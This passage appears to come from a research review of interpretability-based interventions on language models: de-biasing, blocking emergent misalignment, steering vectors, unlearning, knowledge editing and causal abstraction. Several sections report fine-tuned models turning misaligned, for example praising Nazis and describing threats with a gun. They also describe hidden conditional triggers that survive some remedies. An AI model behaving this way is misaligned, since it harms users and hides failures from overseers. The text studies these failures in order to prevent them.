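| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. Choosing features by human judgment worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of gender labels. Neurons were a poor substitute for features, and so few had a meaning that a person could recognise that the researchers gave up on judging them by hand.

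*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task is too easy to validate the method. It reports that a classifier trained on the first-layer embeddings of a different language model, with gender-related words deleted from the biased training data, reached 92.7% on balanced data. A classifier trained on the original unbiased data reached 89%. The 92.7% comes from a single run, and the same approach worked less well with Pythia's embeddings, but words like "she" can be found with a text search, without an autoencoder.

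The objection is fair for this experiment, but deleting words works only if somebody already knows what the shortcut is. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where nobody does. Their experiment could not show this advantage because everyone involved knew that the shortcut was gender. A better test would hide an unfamiliar shortcut in the data and see whether people who had not been told about it could find and remove it.

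*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar idea while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking autoencoder features related to artifacts in the records improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. This control rules out the possibility that blocking any set of features would have helped.

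### Keeping a narrow lesson narrow

Models can also learn unwanted behaviour that doesn't come from shortcuts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a good test case because the training data contain no examples of the broader bad behaviour that a developer could delete.

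In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 as a way of preventing such generalisation. A researcher first finds directions in activation space that seem to represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the program removes each such direction $d$, of length one, from the activation $h$:

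$$h'=h-(h^{\top}d)\,d$$

The model then has to learn the task without using those directions. After training, the researcher switches the removal off. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. It also gave a better balance between misalignment and task performance than their own remedy, early stopping. However, the method requires training autoencoders and interpreting features separately for each model.

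In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) instead selected the features by causal tests. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice to produce a misaligned model. They looked for autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the original and misaligned models, and then steered with each one. To pass, a feature had to make the original model misaligned when steered one way and make the misaligned model behave better when steered the other way. They ranked the features that passed by how much they could change behaviour before the text became incoherent, and kept 20.

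They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall:

$$L_{\text{block}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{base}})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k)^2\Big]$$

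If a feature in $K^+$ rises from 0.5 in the original model to 0.8 in the new one, it adds 0.09 to the penalty. If it falls to 0.3, it adds nothing. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{block}}$.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With $\lambda=10^3$, 21% were misaligned and the text stayed coherent. With $\lambda=10^5$, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. With the layers after the penalised one frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level.

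The same 20 features also worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other kinds of bad advice and on vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so the method had to preserve one bad behaviour while preventing others. Repeating the whole procedure on two other models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

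The control experiments make this some of the best evidence that causal knowledge can improve training. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all, so choosing features with steering tests worked better than choosing them by correlation.

But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so changes to those layers can't have been the only way around the penalty. They then replaced the misaligned model's activation at the penalised layer with the original model's as it generated each token, and the misalignment disappeared. The misalignment therefore still depended on that layer, but apparently on directions outside the 20 blocked features. They searched again and found more features that could control the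 behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

This is consistent with the steering results, which showed that the 20 features were sufficient to change the behaviour but not that they were necessary for it. Fine-tuning also pushes the model to learn the behaviour another way, which testing a finished model does not.

### Do simpler remedies work as well?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so a developer can often stop training in between. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and saved copies during training. Seven of the 24 runs produced misalignment. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of those seven runs, the last copy without statistically significant misalignment had learned at least 90% of the task, and in the other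 two it had learned 75% and 87%. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, this copy came at step 8 of 40 and had learned 93% of the task.

Early stopping requires no autoencoder and no access to activations, and the researchers tested it on far larger models than anyone has used for the feature-based methods. But it requires a test for misalignment to determine when to stop training. GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints were not available, so the researchers instead used a much lower learning rate, which removed about 77% of the misalignment and kept 98% of task performance.

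Another easy remedy is to change the prompts in the training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning substantially lowered emergent misalignment in three settings. This may be because the prompt already accounts for the bad examples, so training does less to make the model malicious in general.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with inoculation prompting, steering during training, steering after training, and a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. Their method gave the best balance between safety and task performance, but the comparison did not include early stopping. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the output penalty as fragile because a little further training without it is enough for misalignment to spread.

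Some simple remedies also hide the problem instead of solving it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt required answers in the form of a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22% of the time.

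In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove this kind of trigger from models trained on insecure code. Inoculation prompting also left triggers, including innocent prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt only in form.

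These results are also a reason for caution about the feature-based methods. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on general questions, so a blocked model might still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a model trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version. Testing a model trained with BLOCK-EM on Dubiński and colleagues' questions would be easy and informative.

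### Pushing features apart

Blocking or swapping a feature works cleanly only if it leaves other features alone. If two features of length one have directions 60 degrees apart, adding 1 along the first raises the reading along the second by 0.5. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce such interference by training an autoencoder whose features are nearly perpendicular. For an activation $x$, its reconstruction $\hat x$ and feature directions $f_j$, they minimise

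$$\frac{\|\hat x-x\|_2}{\|x\|_2}+\lambda\sum_{j<k}(f_j^{\top}f_k)^2$$

The dictionary has far more entries than the activation has dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular. Miller and colleagues prove, under a simplified linear model, that the average unintended effect of an intervention has an upper bound that shrinks as the features overlap less.

The stated motivation for the penalty is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, but the connection is loose. The principle concerns the rules that produce variables, and it does not imply that a network should represent separate concepts at right angles. A model might benefit from overlapping directions for "penguin" and "bird".

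For the main experiment, they inserted an autoencoder with 65,536 features halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that everything the model computed had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems while keeping the feature directions frozen. The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The baseline was the same setup without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses when the autoencoder is inserted.

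Next, they swapped features for men's first names. In a problem about Mike, for example, they turned off the "Mike" feature and turned on the feature for another name. They tried 12 names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 swaps. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and accuracy on the problems hardly changed. When they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the sum right.

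The evidence for less interference is weaker. Without the penalty, the text after a swap preserved an average of 76.3% of the original text's tokens in order. It preserved 77.3% with the strongest penalty, but only 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker ones. The test is also easy, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the name of the person in a word problem doesn't affect the answer. They suggest that perpendicular features might make a model more robust to adversarial inputs, but they haven't tested this.

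Their result is also relevant to Lu and colleagues' finding that models make more errors when two concepts overlap. If the overlap caused the errors, pushing features apart might have raised accuracy, but accuracy did not rise significantly. However, GSM8K problems don't specifically require new combinations of concepts, so we still don't know whether overlap causes the errors.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives a more practical reason to want less entangled representations. Its experiments varied only the model, keeping the data and training method fixed. With each of the three unlearning methods tested, removing the target knowledge did less damage to other knowledge when the model's representations were less entangled.

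### Removing facts where the model looks them up

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. A fact that seems to have been removed often reappears when someone rephrases the question or retrains the model a little. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suspected that the usual methods alter the wrong part of the model. On their account, feed-forward blocks in certain layers first look up facts about a person, and later components extract the one needed to answer the question. Editing only the later components would leave the fact in the model, where a different question could still retrieve it.

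They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes on every layer to predict the athlete's sport and noted where accuracy rose sharply. They then trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes, changing only the weights of the feed-forward blocks in those layers. The loss had one term each for the new answer, the other athletes' sports and ordinary text. For comparison, they applied the same training to the whole model, and to components chosen by the size of their effect on the output.

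All the models learned to give the new answer to the original question. When Guo and colleagues changed the format to multiple choice, however, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than those edited by other methods. They also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited by output effects recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. A probe could also still find the original sport almost every time in the early layers of the models edited by output effects.

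The relearning result comes from a single task. When the researchers changed every athlete in a sport, the models relearned the facts easily whichever method had been used, and with a set of more varied facts, none of them did. A recovery rate of 20% also means some of the knowledge was still there. Someone determined to recover the facts could train for longer than the researchers did, or on more data.

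Later research has increased scepticism about locating knowledge before removing it. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the success of unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. This agrees with part of Guo and colleagues' result, that choosing components by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. The 2025 finding does not directly refute their claim about lookup layers, which they located by a different method. The claimed durability has been neither clearly confirmed nor overturned, and the main evidence for it is still the original experiments.

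Nobody knows where a model stores a fact, so if we judge one localisation method by whether it agrees with another, both could be wrong. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by assigning certain knowledge to specific parameters before the model learns it. It would make sense to test Guo and colleagues' method on such a model.

### Who decides what is unwanted?

All these methods except the orthogonality penalty need somebody to specify what the model should or should not learn. Interchange training needs a whole causal model, unlearning needs a list of facts, and SHIFT needs a person to judge features one at a time. BLOCK-EM automates the selection, but only after someone has produced a misaligned model and a way of recognising misaligned answers. A developer who didn't know that training on bad financial advice could make a model malicious would have neither. But the same features worked across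 several domains, so one group can find them and publish the list, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu have done.

The right choice also depends on the task. Gender is irrelevant to whether a biography describes a nurse or a professor, but a patient's sex matters a great deal for predicting breast cancer. Removing a feature that isn't a cause can still discard useful information, as Nastl and Hardt's experiments with tabular data showed. Autoencoders and steering tests can show what a feature responds to and what it affects, but not whether a model ought to use it.

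People may also misjudge what a feature does. Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature, for example, did not respond to the phrase in French. And people never get to inspect a shortcut that the autoencoder missed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. It also warns that more diverse data may not be enough, because unobserved causes can keep changing the relation between inputs and answers even in a large dataset.

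*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to improve the data or rewards used to train a chatbot. Developers commonly train chatbots on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The paper's procedure looks for concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the others and shows them to the developer, who decides which ones the model should not learn, such as flattery or excessive formatting. The developer's feedback is used to change the rewards or the data before the model learns these concepts. The paper reports that this exposed undesirable signals in existing preference data and reduced unintended learning. The developer does not have to guess in advance which shortcuts the data contain.

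## How reliable are interventions on a running model?

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can change its activations each time it runs, most often by adding a steering vector. This takes little compute and is easy to undo. However, current methods work unevenly across inputs and usually change more than the developer intended. In the broadest comparison so far, prompting balanced effects and side effects better.

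### What would count as control?

Suppose a developer adds a vector for formality at strength $\alpha$. Let $\bar M_c(\alpha)$ be the average score for the target concept, and $\bar M_k(\alpha)$ the average on some other measure, such as fluency, where higher is better. The intended effect $E_c$ and the side effect $D_k$ are

$$E_c(\alpha)=\bar M_c(\alpha)-\bar M_c(0),\qquad D_k(\alpha)=\bar M_k(0)-\bar M_k(\alpha)$$

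If formality rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5, the intended effect is 1.2 and the side effect is 0.4.

A vector that controls formality should have a large effect on formality, even on prompts unlike those used to construct it, and almost no effect on anything the developer wants to preserve. It should also combine predictably with other vectors. Ideally, the effect of adding two vectors is the sum of their separate effects. Averages can hide failures on individual prompts. If a vector raises formality by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is still +1.

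### Steering that works only on average

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. They used 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a model's traits, and two chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each dataset, they built a steering vector from the difference between average activations, added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how strongly the model favoured the answer with the trait. They fitted a line to these results and used its slope to measure how steerable the model is.

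The slope varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the inputs, meaning that the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. Part of the variation depended on whether the answer with the trait was option A or option B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they built the vectors, so balancing the data does not remove this bias.

They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.69 for the larger one. Its average effect was smaller, though. Steering vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

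These were older models giving one-word answers, but the problem persists. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) lists the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer as sources of variation. Researchers have made some progress in predicting which vectors will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour form clearly separate groups. A developer can check both before using a vector.

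### Is it better to ask the model?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

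$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall. The table gives averages over two layers of each model. It also shows how well each method detected the concept in a text, measured by AUC-ROC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
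| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering the model to produce it. Choosing autoencoder features for their detection accuracy did not improve steering either. Joshi and colleagues warn about this gap between decoding a concept and controlling it. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, was the one that trained a direction for both detection and steering.

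The benchmark may have been unfair to sparse autoencoders, because its concepts came from automatically written descriptions of their features, which tend to focus on individual words. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and describe the features in *Steering LLMs?*, the autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA. But this approach requires labelled data for each concept, which removes much of the appeal of a method that learns features without labels.

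Newer steering methods can beat prompting on the AxBench score, but they also have larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and other qualities. One recent method, which adjusts the steering strength at each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the larger model but worsened the other measures by an average of 12% of their range. On both models, any activation method that had a larger intended effect than prompting also had larger side effects overall.

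That average weights eleven measures equally, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently. Activation steering makes it easy to adjust the strength of an intervention, but prompting may have a larger advantage on more capable models. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for ReFT-r1 fell slightly.

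Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after fitting them in English. On the smaller Gemma, using the difference between averages raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But it reduced relevance by 0.61 in the other languages, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency by 0.58, compared with 0.26. Checking only the concept score would have missed these larger losses. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

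### Features that look separate

An intervention could have side effects because one feature represents several concepts, or because features for different concepts affect the same outputs. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated this with computer-generated sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In some runs, they made two properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, occur together more often.

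By the usual correlational measures, the features looked well separated. Most carried information about only one concept, though each concept was spread over roughly ten features. The researchers then took the feature that best matched each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its maximum activity in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ when steering value $i$, the selectivity of the feature is

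$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only the values of other concepts. The average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the model and how often the properties occurred together. A score of 0.3 means that the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each is about 40% as large as the intended change. Sparse shift autoencoders, despite their uniqueness proof, averaged only 0.29 to 0.50.

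When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the features' separate effects explained 98% to 100% of the variation in the combined effect, even when the concepts were strongly correlated in the training data. For example, if steering one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and steering a science feature raises them by 1, steering both should raise them by about 3. A researcher who has measured each feature's side effects can therefore predict their combined effect, even though each feature affects more than one concept.

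This result is also a reason for caution about methods that push features apart during training, because features can occupy separate directions and not interact, yet still change the same concepts in the output. The experiment was limited because it used simple sentences and took its measurements from probes instead of generated text. *ORBIT* (2026) describes steering several attributes at once as relatively underexplored. Its method builds one subspace for all the attributes and rotates activations within it without changing their length.

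### Activations that no input produces

Setting a feature to five times its maximum puts the network in a state it probably never reaches by itself, which may have exaggerated the side effects in that experiment. Gentler interventions can have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even combining two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle. In the paper's experiments on real networks, steering with averages, autoencoder reconstruction and distributed alignment search all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

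The difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. It can be misleading if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave idle. Grant and colleagues give an example with an activation $h$ of four numbers and three hidden units:

$$u_1=\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
$$u_2=\max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The network classifies an input as A if the units add up to more than zero, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$.

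| Input | Activation | $u_1,u_2,u_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Steering appears to succeed because it changes the class of both B inputs to A, but the first input changes class only because of $u_3$, which is zero for every natural input. If we replace either steered activation with the closest mixture of the two natural A activations, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, all three units are zero and the class returns to B.

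A researcher who wants to know how the network normally recognises A would draw the wrong conclusion from this intervention. Even a developer who only wants to change the answer has some reason to care how it happens, because an effect that depends on a normally idle unit may change with the context. In an extended version of the example, the same steered activation leads to A in one context and to a third class in another.

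The proposed remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while searching for a subspace. After a swap, the high-level model specifies which values the altered activation $\hat h$ should represent. The researchers average the natural activations that have those values, call the result $h_{\text{CL}}$, and add a term to the usual loss for distributed alignment search:

$$L=L_{\text{DAS}}+\epsilon\left(\tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

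In the PriceTag experiment with Alpaca, a small $\epsilon$ made the activations more natural without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. This suggests that the original result did not depend on the most unnatural activations.

In a small artificial network, a subspace fitted on one group of classes also transferred better to another group when it was trained with a modified version of the penalty. Differences in how unnatural the activations were during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. However, Grant and colleagues warn that idle parts of the network may still become active even when activations are more natural. The method also needs a high-level model to determine which natural activations to average.

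### Finding a fact and changing it

Model editing makes a change permanent by altering a few of the model's weights. The best-known test did not support the intuitive idea of finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there.

Researchers usually locate a fact by causal tracing. For example, when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. If researchers add noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then restore the original activations at a few layers and measure how much of the probability comes back. ROME, a popular editing method, changes the feed-forward weights in layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on average results from causal tracing.

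Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits worked better at layers where tracing had found the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and measured success by how far an edit raised the probability $p$ of a new, false answer:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

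ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and measures of success. A likely reason is that tracing shows where restoring information is enough to bring back the old answer, whereas an edit can override that answer from many places, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. The edit's location may still matter for other goals, since it affected how easily the old fact came back in the unlearning experiments by Guo and colleagues.

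Overriding one answer is also not the same as changing what a model knows. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, judge edits by four standards. Suppose we edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Rome:

- **Reliability:** it gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.
- **Generalisation:** it also says Rome when we rephrase the question.
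- **Locality:** it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.
- **Portability:** it draws the consequences, such as that the Space Needle is in Italy.

An edit can fail on paraphrases because a different wording produces different activations, which the altered weights may not affect in the same way. It can fail on consequences because the model may have learned separately that the Space Needle is in the United States, and the edit may not change that. An edit can also damage related facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that edited versions of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 scored between 0.41 and 0.65 out of 1 on a test of whether other facts about the edited subject survive, counting only successful edits.

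Ren and colleagues suggest that edits cause wider damage by shifting a model's activations unusually far in directions where they hardly vary from one input to another. If activations normally vary by about 0.001 in one direction, an edit that shifts them by 0.01 moves them ten times as far as usual, but the same shift would be negligible in a direction where they vary by 5. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single edit often moved activations further than their normal variation in many directions, and the effects can build up over repeated edits. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since a large relative change does no harm if that direction doesn't affect later layers.

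Newer methods try to limit the damage. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes several, including AlphaEdit, which restricts changes to directions that should not affect existing knowledge, and WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory. But in tests with complex facts, repeated edits and reasoning tasks, Ren and colleagues found that methods that change a model's weights consistently damaged its core abilities. A simple system that retrieved the new fact and gave it to the model did better in every condition they tested. Retrieval is currently the safer way to keep a model up to date, but it can't replace unlearning because it leaves the old fact in the model.

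### Learning a subspace that can be written to

The results so far suggest that a subspace good for finding a variable may not be good for controlling it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) trains one subspace to do both. Distributed alignment search requires the researcher to supply a complete high-level model, while this method requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them.

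In one example, a multiple-choice question asks what colour coconuts are. Its options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the right answer is C, the second option. The researcher lists the labels in order and specifies that a swap should transfer the position of the chosen option from a source question to this one, the base question. If the source question's answer is in fourth place, the model should now answer the base question with A. The method takes the position of the source answer from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

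To steer without a source question, the researchers train a controller together with the subspace. The controller compares the model's current probabilities for the listed answers with the requested ones, then computes a change to the activation within the subspace. The researchers limit the size of this change to about the largest produced by ordinary swaps, which should help avoid very unnatural activations.

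The method found variables about as well as distributed alignment search when both had the same data and training time, and it was better at tracking the model's mistakes. In swaps on science questions where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the model gave the corresponding wrong answer to the base question 86% of the time with this method, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. A subspace trained on correct answers partly learns the task instead of what the model is doing.

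In tests of control, Gemma-2-2B gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 63.7% of the time on the carried 1 in addition. On the addition task, swaps from real examples did no better than chance (50.8%).

The improvement on multiple-choice questions depended on the choice of subspace. With the same kind of controller attached, a random subspace reached only 34.2%, while one found by distributed alignment search reached 81.7% and one made from the directions in which activations vary most reached 83.9%. Distributed alignment search, a causal method, therefore gave no advantage over using the directions of greatest variation. Training the subspace and the controller together did help.

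The subspaces also depended on the format of the question. Swaps still worked 92% to 96% of the time when the source question used digits instead of letters, but only 45% to 49% of the time when the base question did. The model still answered 95% of these base questions correctly, so it apparently has another way of choosing an answer when the options are digits, which the subspace doesn't control. Distributed alignment search showed the same pattern.

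Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that their tasks have short, explicit lists of answers, and that such a list may be hard to write for a more abstract variable. Writing the list for the carry requires the researcher to solve the sum. They also note that a subspace can pass the swap test by changing the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is supposed to represent.

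## Can incompatible explanations fit the same model?

An intervention can rule out explanations that predict the wrong result and still leave several incompatible ones that predict the right result. Several researchers argue that this happens so often in neural networks that passing a causal test is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Their objection covers several problems with different remedies, and some of these problems don't matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model.

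### An alignment map that can fit anything

In DAS, the alignment between a high-level model and the network is a rotation of activation space, so each variable occupies a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function $\phi$. To swap a variable, a researcher applies $\phi$ to the base and source activations, copies the coordinates assigned to that variable, and maps the result back:

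$$r_{\text{inv}}=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(r_{\text{base}}),\phi(r_{\text{src}}))\big)$$

They proved that if $\phi$ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps that use values some input could produce, and it has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
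- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

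The theorem holds because, if every input has its own activation, $\phi$ can in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ selects an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. An unused activation is always available, because there are only countably many swaps and uncountably many activations that lead to each answer. In PriceTag, for instance, such a map could compare the prices itself and use Alpaca only to print Yes or No. The midpoint model, which did badly with DAS, would then get a perfect score.

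Trained maps come close to this in practice. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether both pairs had the same relation, equal or unequal. With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With a flexible nonlinear map, the scores were almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network stored the variables disappeared. The most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% even on a network with random weights.

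Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. They found perfect nonlinear alignments in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they violate its last assumption. The flexible maps failed on the four-vector task when the algorithm stored the first vector unchanged. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was still too small.

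### What justifies a linear map?

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. One reason is that, after a normalisation step, attention heads and feed-forward blocks multiply the activation by a matrix, so they can read a linear subspace directly. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network, later components may be unable to use it.

There is also some direct evidence from networks with known algorithms. Sutter and colleagues used interchange training to make a small network follow one of two logically equivalent formulas:

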